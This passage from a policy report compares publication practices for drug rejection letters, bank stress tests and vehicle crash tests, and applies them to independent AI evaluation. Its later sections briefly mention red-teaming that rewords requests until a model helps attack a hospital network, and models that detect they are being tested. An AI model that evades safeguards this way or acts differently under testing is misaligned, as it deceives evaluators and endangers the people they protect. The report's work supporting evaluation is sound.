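The evidence that publication helps rivals is stronger. A competitor requested PTC's report, presumably because it expected to learn something. The FDA advertised its letters as a way for developers to avoid common missteps, and the April petition treated this as an admission that the letters help competitors find shortcuts. Both sides therefore agree that other companies learn from the letters, but they disagree about whether that is a harm. A company that learned from its own failed trial loses part of its advantage over rivals, while patients benefit if no other company repeats the failure. The petition warns that companies might attempt fewer risky drugs if they lost enough of that advantage, but so far this is a prediction.

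Readers may also misunderstand a letter because it contains only the regulator's criticisms. Dickos and Butler agree that the letters are one-sided. Bad publicity could drive investors away from a drug that further work might have saved. But the companies' announcements were one-sided too, as Lurie's figures indicate, and Capricor could correct the record by publishing a reply. Analysts told BioSpace that investors saw the first release as "unanimously positive". That is some evidence against the prediction of panic, although investors like to know more about the companies they trade in, and most of those letters were old news.

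EFPIA's best argument is that a company can prove a disclosure was harmful only after it has happened, when a court can no longer undo it. EFPIA therefore asked the EMA to err on the side of secrecy. Nobody can prove a future loss, but the European court asked only for an explanation of which data would cause harm and how, which a company with a secret laboratory method can give. If regulators withheld everything that might do damage, they would have to accept nearly every claim, including the 172 for information that was already public. Secrecy can also cause irreversible harm, for instance when doctors prescribe a drug because they have seen only the two trials in seven in which it worked.

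Publication may also change what companies write down. A senior official at the drug company Janssen advised others to keep sensitive information out of their study reports, according to Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy*. Omitting a supplier's price does no damage, but it would be more serious if companies began to leave out material that the regulator needs. A regulator can at least demand missing information as a condition of approval. In June 2026, Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued that releasing the American letters immediately could also hinder discussion between the FDA and companies, according to RAPS's *Expert*.

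### Who should have to prove what

The record in drug regulation does not support taking a company's word that information is commercially sensitive. When companies had to give reasons and someone else judged them, three in four claims failed. Companies do have some legitimate secrets, and the EMA accepted 109 claims in a year.

The burden of proof matters most for poorly explained claims, which made up the largest group of rejections. If the public has to show that disclosure is harmless, all of those passages stay secret, because outsiders cannot argue about text they have not read. If the company has to show how a rival could use the information, it can usually do so easily for a real secret, because it knows its own business best. EFPIA suggested that the EMA might review redactions only when somebody requested a document. Under that system, the 345 passages whose redaction the EMA refused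 would have stayed hidden until a reader challenged them.

The size of each redaction also matters. The EMA accepted claims of commercial sensitivity on 134 pages across 48 documents. Documents averaged about 400 pages, so withholding all 48 in full would have hidden roughly 19,000 pages. Under the EMA's rules, Anthropic would have had to separately justify withholding each passage of the appendix it cut from its February 2026 risk report.

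Redacting line by line takes a lot of staff time. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, favoured publishing rejection letters but decided against it in office. He later wrote that the obstacle "was never industry objections; it was FDA resources", according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. The EMA saves some of that time by having companies prepare the redactions, but it still lacked the staff to meet its original deadline of 60 days after a drug's authorisation. It sent back 14 of the first 54 packages because companies had prepared them incorrectly. It now aims to publish within 120 days of its committee's opinion.

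The company should therefore see the text first, mark individual passages and give its reasons by a fixed date. Someone other than the company should then decide whether to withhold those passages. The April petition's request for ten days' notice fits this arrangement, because the company could point out a secret that officials had missed but could not block the rest of the letter. In the invented AI case, the company could not keep its research speed-up of 1.8 secret just by marking it confidential. It would have to explain what a rival could do with the number, and it would probably lose if it had already given investors a similar one.

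## Can publishing a result cause harm? The record of bank stress tests

Drug companies mostly fear that publication will help their competitors. Bank supervisors have a more urgent worry, because an accurate report that a bank is weak can make depositors and lenders pull out their money, and a bank that could have survived the weakness itself may then fail. Banking is therefore where we should most expect an accurate result to do harm. Yet since 2009 American supervisors have published stress test results for individual banks, while keeping most of their other findings secret.

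### From an imagined recession to a published number

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession. Capital is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, runs the country's tests. According to its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), the stress test rules apply to banks with at least $100 billion in assets.

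The Fed tests banks against a hypothetical recession. For the 2026 test of 32 banks, it assumed that unemployment would peak at 10 per cent, house prices would fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices by 39 per cent, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). It projects each bank's losses and income through that recession and compares the remaining capital with a minimum.

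A bank with $100 billion in risk-adjusted assets and $12 billion in capital has a capital ratio of 12 per cent. If, in the test, it would lose $9 billion on its loans and investments and earn $4 billion from its other business, its capital would fall to $7 billion, or 7 per cent. The minimum is 4.5 per cent, so the bank passes.

The result also affects how much capital the bank must hold in normal times. Particle News' *Fed sets final bank by bank capital requirements effective Oct 1* gives the requirement as a 4.5 per cent minimum, plus a stress buffer of at least 2.5 per cent, plus a surcharge for the largest banks. The buffer depends mainly on the projected fall, which is five percentage points in this example, so the bank would need about 9.5 per cent. Each extra point would require another $1 billion in capital, so banks care about the result even if no investor reads it.

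### What bank examiners keep secret

Ordinary examinations cover much more than a bank's capital. American supervisors rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and they write to the bank about specific faults. The ratings and letters are **confidential supervisory information**. Under federal rules, even the bank's copy remains the supervisor's property, and the bank may not publish it without permission. FOIA's Exemption 8 also lets agencies withhold examination reports and related records, whether or not they contain business secrets.

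Supervisors want to avoid bank runs and want bankers to speak frankly. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2013) cites earlier research on how disclosure can make it harder for a regulator to collect information from banks. AI evaluators face a similar access problem, although bank examiners have a legal right to enter banks.

A bank must also keep its own rating secret, whereas drug companies could choose which of the FDA's criticisms to announce. Because no bank can advertise a good rating, a bank's silence gives depositors no reason to suspect a bad one.

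But this secrecy can seriously harm the public. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors learned this only after the collapse, from a review led by Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice-chair for supervision. Earlier publication might have forced the bank's managers to act, or it might have started the run sooner.

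Stress tests are the main exception to the secrecy. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Fed to test large banks every year and publish at least a summary of the results. The Fed had already published results for individual banks before the law passed, during a financial crisis.

### Bad news with money behind it

By early 2009 American banks had lost so much on mortgages that investors could not tell which banks were safe. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech he gave as Fed chairman, Bernanke (2009) said investors had lost confidence partly because they expected heavy losses and partly because the range of possible losses seemed unusually wide. A published estimate could narrow that range even if it showed heavy losses.

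Supervisors tested the 19 largest banks, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. More than 150 examiners and analysts worked on the test for ten weeks. Each bank submitted its own estimates. The examiners then corrected optimistic assumptions, compared the banks with one another and checked the figures against statistical models. They estimated that the banks would lose 9.1 per cent of the value of their loans over two years, a higher rate than in the 1930s.

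The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) estimated that the 19 banks tested could lose about $600 billion over 2009 and 2010, and that ten of them needed a combined $185 billion in additional capital. Asset sales, other transactions and better-than-expected earnings had already covered about $110 billion, leaving $75 billion to raise. The Fed published figures for every bank by name. It acknowledged that this departed from "the standard practice of keeping examination information confidential" and said that greater clarity would help restore confidence.

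The ten banks had a month to write a plan and six months to carry it out. The test was part of the government's bank rescue, according to GAO, the auditor that works for Congress. The Treasury promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it privately, so a creditor who read that a bank was short of capital could also see where the money would come from.

Bernanke, describing his own programme four days after the results came out, reported that all ten banks had promised to meet the deadline and that several planned to sell shares or to borrow without a government guarantee. Nine of them kept that promise and filled the gap without new money from the Treasury, while GMAC, a car lender, needed more public capital.

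Outsiders could also check the test to some extent. The Fed had published its method two weeks before the results, and Bernanke could point to two independent estimates of loan losses that fell on either side of the Fed's figure. The International Monetary Fund's estimate implied losses of about 8 per cent, and a rating agency's was about 4¾ per cent a year.

### European banks that passed and then needed rescuing

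In July 2010 European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks. Only seven failed, and their combined shortfall was €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later Ireland accepted an €85 billion rescue, largely because of the cost of saving its banks. In March 2011 the Irish central bank published the results of a much harsher test, which found that four Irish banks needed another €24 billion.

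The 2010 test had been lenient on investors' main worry, that governments might not repay their debts. It counted losses on government bonds that banks held for trading but not on the much larger amounts they intended to keep.

The European Banking Authority, a new EU agency, ran the next test and reported in July 2011 that eight of 90 banks had failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a French-Belgian lender, had a capital ratio of 10.4 per cent at the end of the test's recession scenario, more than twice the 5 per cent pass mark. By October it could no longer borrow enough to fund itself. Belgium, France and Luxembourg broke it up and agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing. Dexia relied heavily on short-term loans, and the test measured whether banks had enough capital, not whether lenders would keep renewing those loans.

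Neither rescue is good evidence that publishing accurate results is dangerous. The banks were already in trouble, and the published results had made them look safer than they were. Anyone who lent to Dexia because of its score was harmed by a weak test.

The American test reassured investors despite reporting bad news, but the European tests, which found almost no problems, did not. One likely reason is that investors had little cause to believe such good results in the middle of a debt crisis. Another likely reason is that each European government backed its own banks, and some of those governments could barely borrow. The two reasons are connected, because a supervisor without the money to cover a capital shortfall has a reason to avoid finding one.

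With only three episodes, we can't separate the effects of these causes from those of other events, such as the American economy's recovery later in 2009. Goldstein and Leitner see the same problem in the evidence generally, because governments often combine disclosure with other measures. They suspect that the government published the 2009 results mainly to convince investors that its guarantees were credible.

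For an AI evaluator, the closest equivalent to the Treasury's money is a repair. In the invented case, the institute's statement that a safeguard had failed would probably cause less alarm if it came with a date for the full repair and a promise to retest. The European tests also suggest that publishing a good result can cause harm. If the institute had simply endorsed the company's own test of 40 plainly worded requests, a hospital could have been worse off than if the institute had published nothing.

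### When secrecy keeps banks funded

Economists have worked out more precisely how an accurate result could do damage. Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks’ Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, describe four costs:

- Weak banks may lose the chance to share risks with stronger ones.
- Managers may make short-sighted decisions in order to pass.
- Depositors and lenders may overreact to a published result, partly because each expects the others to react.
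- Traders may do less research of their own, so supervisors learn less from market prices.

Goldstein and Sapra still favour publishing results because they think it makes the financial system as a whole more stable, though they accept that it may make individual banks less efficient.

Goldstein and Leitner analyse the first harm with a mathematical model. Suppose four banks have assets worth 1.3, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7, and investors will fund a bank only if they expect its assets to be worth at least 1. If investors know these four values but not which bank has which, they value each bank at the average, 1.025, and fund all four. If the supervisor publishes each bank's value, investors fund the first two and refuse the other two, even though no bank's assets have changed.

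This is the **Hirshleifer effect**, named after the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Information can make it impossible to insure against a risk. For example, nobody could insure a house against fire if everyone already knew which houses would burn.

In a crisis, the supervisor can no longer keep every bank funded by staying silent. Suppose a recession takes 0.1 off the value of each bank, leaving them worth 1.2, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.6. The average is now 0.925, so investors who know nothing more will fund none of them. If the supervisor disclosed every bank's value, investors would fund only the two strong banks. If it revealed only which bank is the weakest, investors would fund the other three, because their average value is about 1.03.

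The case for secrecy also weakens if banks know their own strength. In normal times, the bank worth 1.3 has to accept a price of 1.025 to join the pool. It might do so for protection against its own assets falling below 1. If staying above 1 is worth an extra 0.5 to the bank, and the chance of falling below is one in five, that protection is worth only 0.1 (a fifth of 0.5), so the bank will refuse any price below 1.2. Once it leaves, the remaining three banks average about 0.93, and investors fund none of them through the pool. The supervisor therefore has to reveal something even in normal times. Banks usually know a good deal about themselves, so this version seems more realistic than the one in which secrecy works.

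Partial disclosure in the model is also honest, because the supervisor announces the grading rule in advance and investors understand that some banks with the high grade are weak. A supervisor who quietly passed weak banks while describing the test as strict would deceive investors, who would stop believing the grades once they found out. The model therefore does not support results like those of 2010 and 2011.

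### How investors reacted

Goldstein and Leitner cite three studies finding that stress tests give investors new information. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014) examined share prices around the 2009 American test. Investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much, and shares fell further at banks whose shortfall was larger than expected. An evaluator that published only a pass or a fail would have told those investors little they did not already know.

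Petrella and Resti (2013) studied the 2011 European stress test, which Dexia passed, and found that investors still valued the information. The European Banking Authority had published detailed figures on each bank, including its holdings of government debt, so sceptical analysts could apply their own harsher assumptions. Detailed evidence can therefore be useful even when the official verdict is wrong, which is a good reason for AI evaluators to publish such evidence along with their verdicts.

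Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) studied the Fed's later tests and found that share prices moved more than usual and more shares changed hands when results came out, especially for riskier banks and those with more debt. They found no sign that outsiders were producing less research of their own, which is evidence against the fourth item on Goldstein and Sapra's list.

A bank's share price can fall without harm, since the old price may have been too high. Publication would do harm if a sound bank lost its funding, or if a weak one collapsed when it could have recovered, and studies of share prices are poorly suited to detecting either. Recent American tests have also produced little bad news to react to. No bank failed the 2025 test, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. The evidence therefore makes it hard to argue that published results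 regularly cause panic, but it is less useful for predicting what an alarming result would do in a calm year.

### Should banks see the test in advance?

A regulator can publish a bank's stress test result without publishing the full test. For years the Fed published banks' results, the hypothetical recession it tested them against, and a general description of its methods, but not the full models it used to estimate each bank's losses.

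The main argument for secrecy is that banks would game a test they could see. Suppose the Fed's model assumes that every commercial property loan loses 10 per cent in a recession, although hotel loans lose 20 per cent and warehouse loans 5 per cent. A bank that knew this could switch from warehouse loans to hotel loans, which pay higher interest. This would increase its true risk without increasing its projected losses. If many banks did the same, they would all be exposed to a risk that the model underestimates. AI evaluators hide their test questions for a similar reason.

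Banks answered that these secret models determined how much capital they had to hold. In December 2024 a group of trade associations, including the American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute and the Ohio Bankers League, sued the Fed (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests*, 2025). They complained that opaque models produced volatile results (Hintze, 2026). A bank whose requirement rose could not tell whether its loans had become riskier or the Fed had changed its models.

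The court never ruled on that complaint. In May 2025 the two sides told the court they would pause the lawsuit, and the Fed agreed to disclose its models in full, according to *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*. Michelle Bowman, who had by then succeeded Barr as vice-chair for supervision, later said she was disappointed that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

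In October 2025 the Fed's board voted 6–1 for proposals to publish the models and invite comments on them. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that the published documents would cover the models' equations, variables and assumptions, and the reasons for them. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025), a staff memo, also asked the board to seek comment on the framework for designing the imagined recessions.

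Barr, who remained on the board, became the chief critic. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026), he argued that public comment on the models would make the tests stagnate, and that this was already happening. The Fed had decided to freeze banks' stress buffers while it considered the comments, so the 2026 test would not change them. In the results, released in June, the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since the system was reformed in 2020, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). That could mean the banks had become safer, or that the test had become easier.

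The board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1. The Fed will ask for public comment on its scenarios every year and will average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The averaging begins in 2028 so that it uses only models the public has had a chance to criticise. The fullest account of the rules is 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially altering their overall level. Barr warned that the changes would significantly weaken the tests and therefore the banks.

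Economic theory does not settle the dispute. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams accept that revealing the regulator's model leads banks to game the test, but they show that under secrecy, a bank that can't predict how the model will treat a loan may refuse to make it, even if the loan would benefit society. The regulator could encourage such lending by making the secret test easier. Some disclosure may still be better, for example if capital shortfalls would not do much harm.

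European stress tests are only partly comparable with American ones. Zhao (2023) notes that European regulators commonly disclose their methods in full, which helps banks understand their own risks but also helps them manipulate the information they report. European banks have more room to do this because they make their own projections under the regulator's rules. The Fed runs its own models, so an American bank would more likely have to change what it lends or holds to improve its result. That is harder to do quickly, but it matters more if it makes the bank riskier.

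Complete secrecy is also hard to maintain, because a bank sees its own results every year and can work out parts of the model from them. The largest banks can afford the most analysts to do this. Publishing the model gives smaller banks and independent researchers the same information, and researchers may find the blind spot about hotels before a bank exploits it.

Regulators can prevent one kind of gaming by testing balance sheets from a date before the scenarios are published. The Fed published its proposed scenarios for 2026 in October 2025 but tested the banks' balance sheets as they stood on 31 December, which left the banks two months to adjust. The Fed changed parts of the scenarios after receiving comments and updated financial data, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, but the proposals still gave banks an early idea of what to prepare for. Under the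 Fed's October proposals, later tests would use balance sheets from 30 September. A bank that first saw the scenario in October could then no longer change the balance sheet being tested, though it could still arrange its lending around a published model.

Lowering the stakes would further reduce the temptation to game the tests. Barr has favoured making them non-binding and raising the minimum capital that every bank must hold. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants supervisors to use the tests to look for weaknesses, not to set capital requirements. Banks would then also have a weaker claim to see the tests in advance. Similarly, if a government used a score to decide whether a company could release its AI model, the company could fairly demand to know how officials had calculated it. An institute that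 only publishes its findings owes the company much less advance detail about the test.

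## Can evaluators publish without the maker's consent? Vehicle crash tests

Organisations that crash-test cars can buy the cars themselves, so a maker can't stop a bad result by refusing access. Testers have published results for named models since the late 1970s. They rarely need laws that force companies to supply evidence, which is how drug regulators and bank supervisors get much of theirs.

### How testers get the cars

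The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, chooses vehicle models that it expects to sell well or that have new structures or safety equipment. It buys them from dealerships across the country. In a 2004 consumer FAQ, NHTSA called it a common misperception that makers supply the vehicles. It publishes its test procedures, reports and ratings. ABC News contrasted this openness with CAISI, which has stopped publishing its research.

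The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, also buys cars from dealers, according to its *About our tests*. A maker that requests a test outside the regular schedule reimburses the institute for the car.

Makers run some IIHS tests themselves and submit video, photographs, measurements of the damage and readings from the dummy's sensors. IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) limits this to makers and models with a suitable record. A newcomer may submit only the passenger-side version of one crash test, and only after IIHS has given its car a good rating in the driver-side version. IIHS destroys the detailed data once it has settled the rating, so outsiders cannot recheck a rating based on a maker's own test.

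Euro NCAP, which European governments and motoring organisations support, takes money from makers more routinely. Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained* states that each member organisation sponsors at least one model a year and that makers can sponsor their own cars through the same process. RAC's *What is Euro NCAP?* explains that testers still obtain the car independently, by buying anonymously from dealers or, if the model is not yet on sale, by selecting early cars at the factory.

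Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Specification, Sponsorship, Testing and Retesting Protocol*, a sponsor agrees to pay for the tests and for publishing the result. The sponsor may withdraw, but Euro NCAP can then bill it. If a model is still unrated six months after the first cars are registered, a member may take over the sponsorship. A car stays on sale after its maker withdraws, whereas companies in METR's industry report could withdraw silently and end access to their unreleased models.

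### Four stars in five months

NHTSA's tests began with cars from model year 1979 and produced engineering measurements, such as the load on a dummy's thigh bones. By the time *The New Car Assessment Program* (Hackney and Kahane, 1995) described the system, NHTSA was also rating cars from one to five stars. IIHS began its own ratings in 1995.

Euro NCAP published its first results, for seven small cars, on 4 February 1997. Rover soon withdrew its 100 model from sale because the result had put off so many buyers, according to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*. The AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017) reports that carmakers attacked the tests, claiming that cars would have to be built like battering rams to pass and that nobody could produce a four-star car.

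Euro NCAP (1997) recorded that five months later Volvo's S40 earned four stars, the only one of 13 family cars to do so. This showed that the makers were wrong about what was possible, but not that the ratings had made cars safer, since Volvo could hardly have redesigned a car in five months. The steady stream of four-star cars that followed is better evidence that makers responded to the ratings. The Renault Laguna became the first five-star car in June 2001, according to the European Commission's *Car safety*. The Renault Modus earned five stars in November 2004, after critics had suggested that this was too much to ask of a small car.

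### Do better ratings mean fewer deaths?

In its 1992 budget, Congress told NHTSA to find out whether its crash-test scores predicted deaths and injuries on real roads. This is hard to measure because deaths and injuries depend on the driver as well as the car. A fast car that is popular with young men will have many fatal crashes even if it protects people well.

Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, avoided this problem by comparing the two cars in each head-on collision. Because both cars are in the same crash, it hardly matters who was driving badly beforehand. He found 396 fatal collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts and NHTSA had tested both models or very similar ones. He calculated how many drivers would be expected to die in each group of cars, given the cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes.

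In 125 of these collisions, one car had a chest reading above 56 g (56 times the acceleration of gravity) in NHTSA's test and the other had a lower reading. Kahane's formulas predicted 68.2 driver deaths in the worse-scoring cars and 77.6 in the better-scoring ones. The actual numbers were 80 and 74, which are 1.17 and 0.95 times the predictions. The risk of death was therefore about 19 per cent lower in the better-scoring cars.

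A combined score for the head, chest and legs raised the difference to 26 per cent. But Kahane had chosen the score's weights to fit these same crashes, so it would probably do less well on new ones. Overall, he estimated that the risk of death was 20 to 25 per cent lower.

IIHS (2025) reports larger differences. In a head-on crash with a similar vehicle, the driver of a car rated good in the original IIHS front test is 46 per cent less likely to die than the driver of a car rated poor. In crashes on the driver's side, the driver of a car rated good in the original side test is 70 per cent less likely to die than the driver of one rated poor. Such estimates can be very imprecise. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) put the reduction in the odds of death in head-on crashes at 74 per cent, with a range from 28 to 91.

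Ratings are less informative about people and crashes that the tests do not represent. *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers* found no link between IIHS side ratings and deaths among adults in the back seat. In cars rated good, 58 per cent of these passengers died, compared with 55 per cent in cars rated poor. But the comparison included only 172 passengers, all in crashes that killed someone, so it could easily have missed a benefit. In 1995, GAO's *Highway Safety* also questioned whether NHTSA's results were consistent enough to guide buyers.

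Even a perfect link between ratings and deaths would not prove that publishing the ratings saved lives. Belted drivers' risk in head-on collisions fell by 20 to 25 per cent between the 1979 and 1991 models, but Kahane did not estimate how much of this fall NHTSA's programme caused. By 1994 most cars met the legal injury limits in the programme's 35 mph tests, although the law required them to do so only at 30 mph, which suggests that the programme had some effect.

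### Building for the test

Some makers improved only the side of the car that IIHS tested. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Makers strengthened the driver's side, but IIHS found that they had not always done the same on the passenger side, so it added a passenger-side test in 2017. In 2022 it added a dummy in the back seat to its main front test, to encourage makers to protect rear passengers better.

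Designing for one test could even make a car worse in other crashes. Hackney and Kahane discussed the concern that makers might tune a car's front to absorb a 35 mph impact and leave it badly suited to crashes at other speeds. A test also loses its influence once nearly every car does well, a criticism GAO made of NHTSA's ratings in *Vehicle Safety* (2005). The report credited the ratings with encouraging safer cars but found that the scores now differed little.

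Carmakers can prepare for Euro NCAP's tests by reading its protocols. Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* explains that it updates its requirements every three years. This preparation is mostly useful, since a stronger frame also protects people in real crashes. Preparation is riskier with AI models, because a model trained to refuse a test's exact requests may still help when someone rewords them. An AI evaluator therefore needs to keep its test secret and change it more often than Euro NCAP does.

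### When only the maker has the evidence

A tester can buy a car but can't buy the record of a crash on a public road. If the car was driving itself, the maker may hold the most useful data. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions. The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises.

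NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, effective 16 June. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, noted that the change ended a one-day deadline for reports. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* pointed out that companies no longer have to report a crash involving a driver-assistance system just because a vehicle needed towing.

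NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) settles most questions of confidentiality in advance. The agency told companies that it intended to publish nearly everything on the form and, citing the Supreme Court's food-stamp ruling, gave "no assurance to you to the contrary". The FAA gave Boeing no such explicit warning when Boeing submitted its documents on the 737 MAX.

Companies may still claim confidentiality for three fields: the system's version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Without them, a reader can learn that a crash occurred but very little about why.

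Tesla uses this exception far more than its rivals. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated in October 2026, found that Tesla had filed about 85 per cent of the industry's driver-assistance reports and redacted the narrative in 99.9 per cent of them. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. If an ordinary crash narrative revealed valuable secrets, those companies would presumably redact theirs too.

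Electrek, which campaigns against the redactions, has matched some of the redacted reports to local news by comparing places, times and car models. By mid-October it had identified nine fatal crashes this way. In one, in Ohio, news outlets had described the vehicle that hit a motorcyclist only as a sedan. A system that was on within 30 seconds of a crash did not necessarily cause it, and readers need the missing narrative to tell whether it did.

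The Washington Post sued under FOIA in 2024 for the full records. Tesla argued that competitors could use them to "assess the efficacy" of its technology, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*. A federal judge in Washington largely agreed, Mealey's reported in *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge ruled that the narratives and version data were confidential because disclosing them would cause competitive harm, but that NHTSA had not shown the same for the data on operating conditions.

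In May 2026 Tesla voluntarily disclosed a different set of narratives. It had redacted all 17 of its reports on robotaxi crashes in Austin, but Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* found that it had refiled them in full. In several cases another driver had rear-ended a stationary Tesla. In two others, a remote operator took over a robotaxi that needed help and drove it into a fence or a construction barricade.

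The narratives are a few sentences long and contain no engineering detail that a competitor could obviously copy. Competitors could learn that the cars sometimes needed human help, but people who share the road with them would want to know that too. The redactions may also have hurt Tesla, because anyone who saw only the number of crashes could have blamed the cars for all of them.

Companies can also escape the duty to report by not knowing about a crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes how Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later. Ford collected data to evaluate its driver-assistance system, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require reports from any company that is technically able to monitor its vehicles' performance.

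### Renting a model

An evaluator can buy access to a released AI model and publish what it finds, without the contracts that govern tests before release. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 are most like cars, because a tester has its own copy that the developer cannot alter or take back.

Customers rent access to most leading American models, which stay on the developer's computers. The developer can watch a test, change the model halfway through or close the tester's account. Evaluators could try to buy access anonymously, as Euro NCAP does with cars, but a developer can easily notice a long series of hacking requests.

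They also have to accept the developer's terms of service. In 2025, OpenAI's terms forbade users to bypass its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy forbade it without the company's authorisation. Neither contained a general ban on publishing test scores. An evaluator could therefore publish how well a model answered science questions, but would break the rules by rewording a request until the model helped to attack a hospital's network. Companies often revise their terms, so an evaluator needs to check them before each test.

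### Contracts that ban benchmarks

Some software companies do forbid customers to publish test scores. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's performed badly. Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison reportedly called the university and demanded that it fire DeWitt. Oracle then changed its licence to forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission. Other database companies adopted similar terms, which became known as **DeWitt clauses**.

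Researchers continued to test commercial databases, but often called them "DBMS-X" or "System A" in their papers. Readers could learn that a leading product was slow at some task but not which product it was. UK AISI's anonymized results from May 2024 left buyers of AI models with the same problem.

American law offers some protection against these clauses. In 2003 a New York court stopped the security software company Network Associates from using a term that restricted reviews and benchmark results, because the wording was deceptive. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids many standard contract terms that prevent individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments. The Act protects individuals, so an organisation such as METR might not be able to rely on it.

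Competition has led some companies to drop the clauses. The database company Databricks dropped its clause in 2021, and its rival Snowflake followed during a public argument over whose system was faster. Amazon's cloud terms have allowed customers to publish benchmarks if they disclose everything needed to repeat them. That condition is reasonable for a speed test, but it could force a safety evaluator to publish its secret questions or a working attack.

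### A safe harbour for researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue independent researchers or suspend their accounts if they test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

The promise about accounts matters because a company can end a test without going to court. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political ads on its site, citing users' privacy. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI safety researchers who bypass technical protections. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

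Developers can object that a researcher and a criminal may type the same request, and that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent organisations, such as universities, could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Independent vetting would also make it harder for a developer to protect only the researchers it likes.

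The EU's code of practice already gives qualifying evaluators of released models free access and protection from retaliation. Elsewhere, if a maker banned an evaluator from using its model, the ban would come too late to stop a report that was ready to publish, but it could prevent the next one. An evaluator who fears losing access to even the public version might soften a harsh finding, just as fear of losing pre-deployment access can lead one to do.

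## Where the three comparisons break down for frontier models

Frontier models differ from cars, drugs and banks in several ways. For example, a model's test results, unlike a car's, can help someone cause the harm being tested for. A model can also detect that it is being tested, which a drug can't do. Some of these differences are good reasons to change a rule on publication, but none of them justifies keeping everything secret.

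### Findings that are dangerous in themselves

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). A public evaluator with access to those models might have found the weaknesses too.

The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no developer can repair them by retraining a model. Everyone who uses the affected methods has to switch to newer "post-quantum" ones, which rely on different mathematics. The two companies had expected their own switch to take several years but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and did not publish their own methods.

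The public received a warning and practical advice, but outsiders could not judge the urgency for themselves. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to switch immediately, partly because adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA describing a "significant threat" and British officials saying there was "no immediate threat". Both may be right, since a message that must stay secret for ten years is already at risk from an attack that will become possible in five.

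Outsiders could check the two attacks that Anthropic published in July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. Subtler results, like the one on AES, need experts to check them. Outsiders can't do either kind of check when a company withholds the method.

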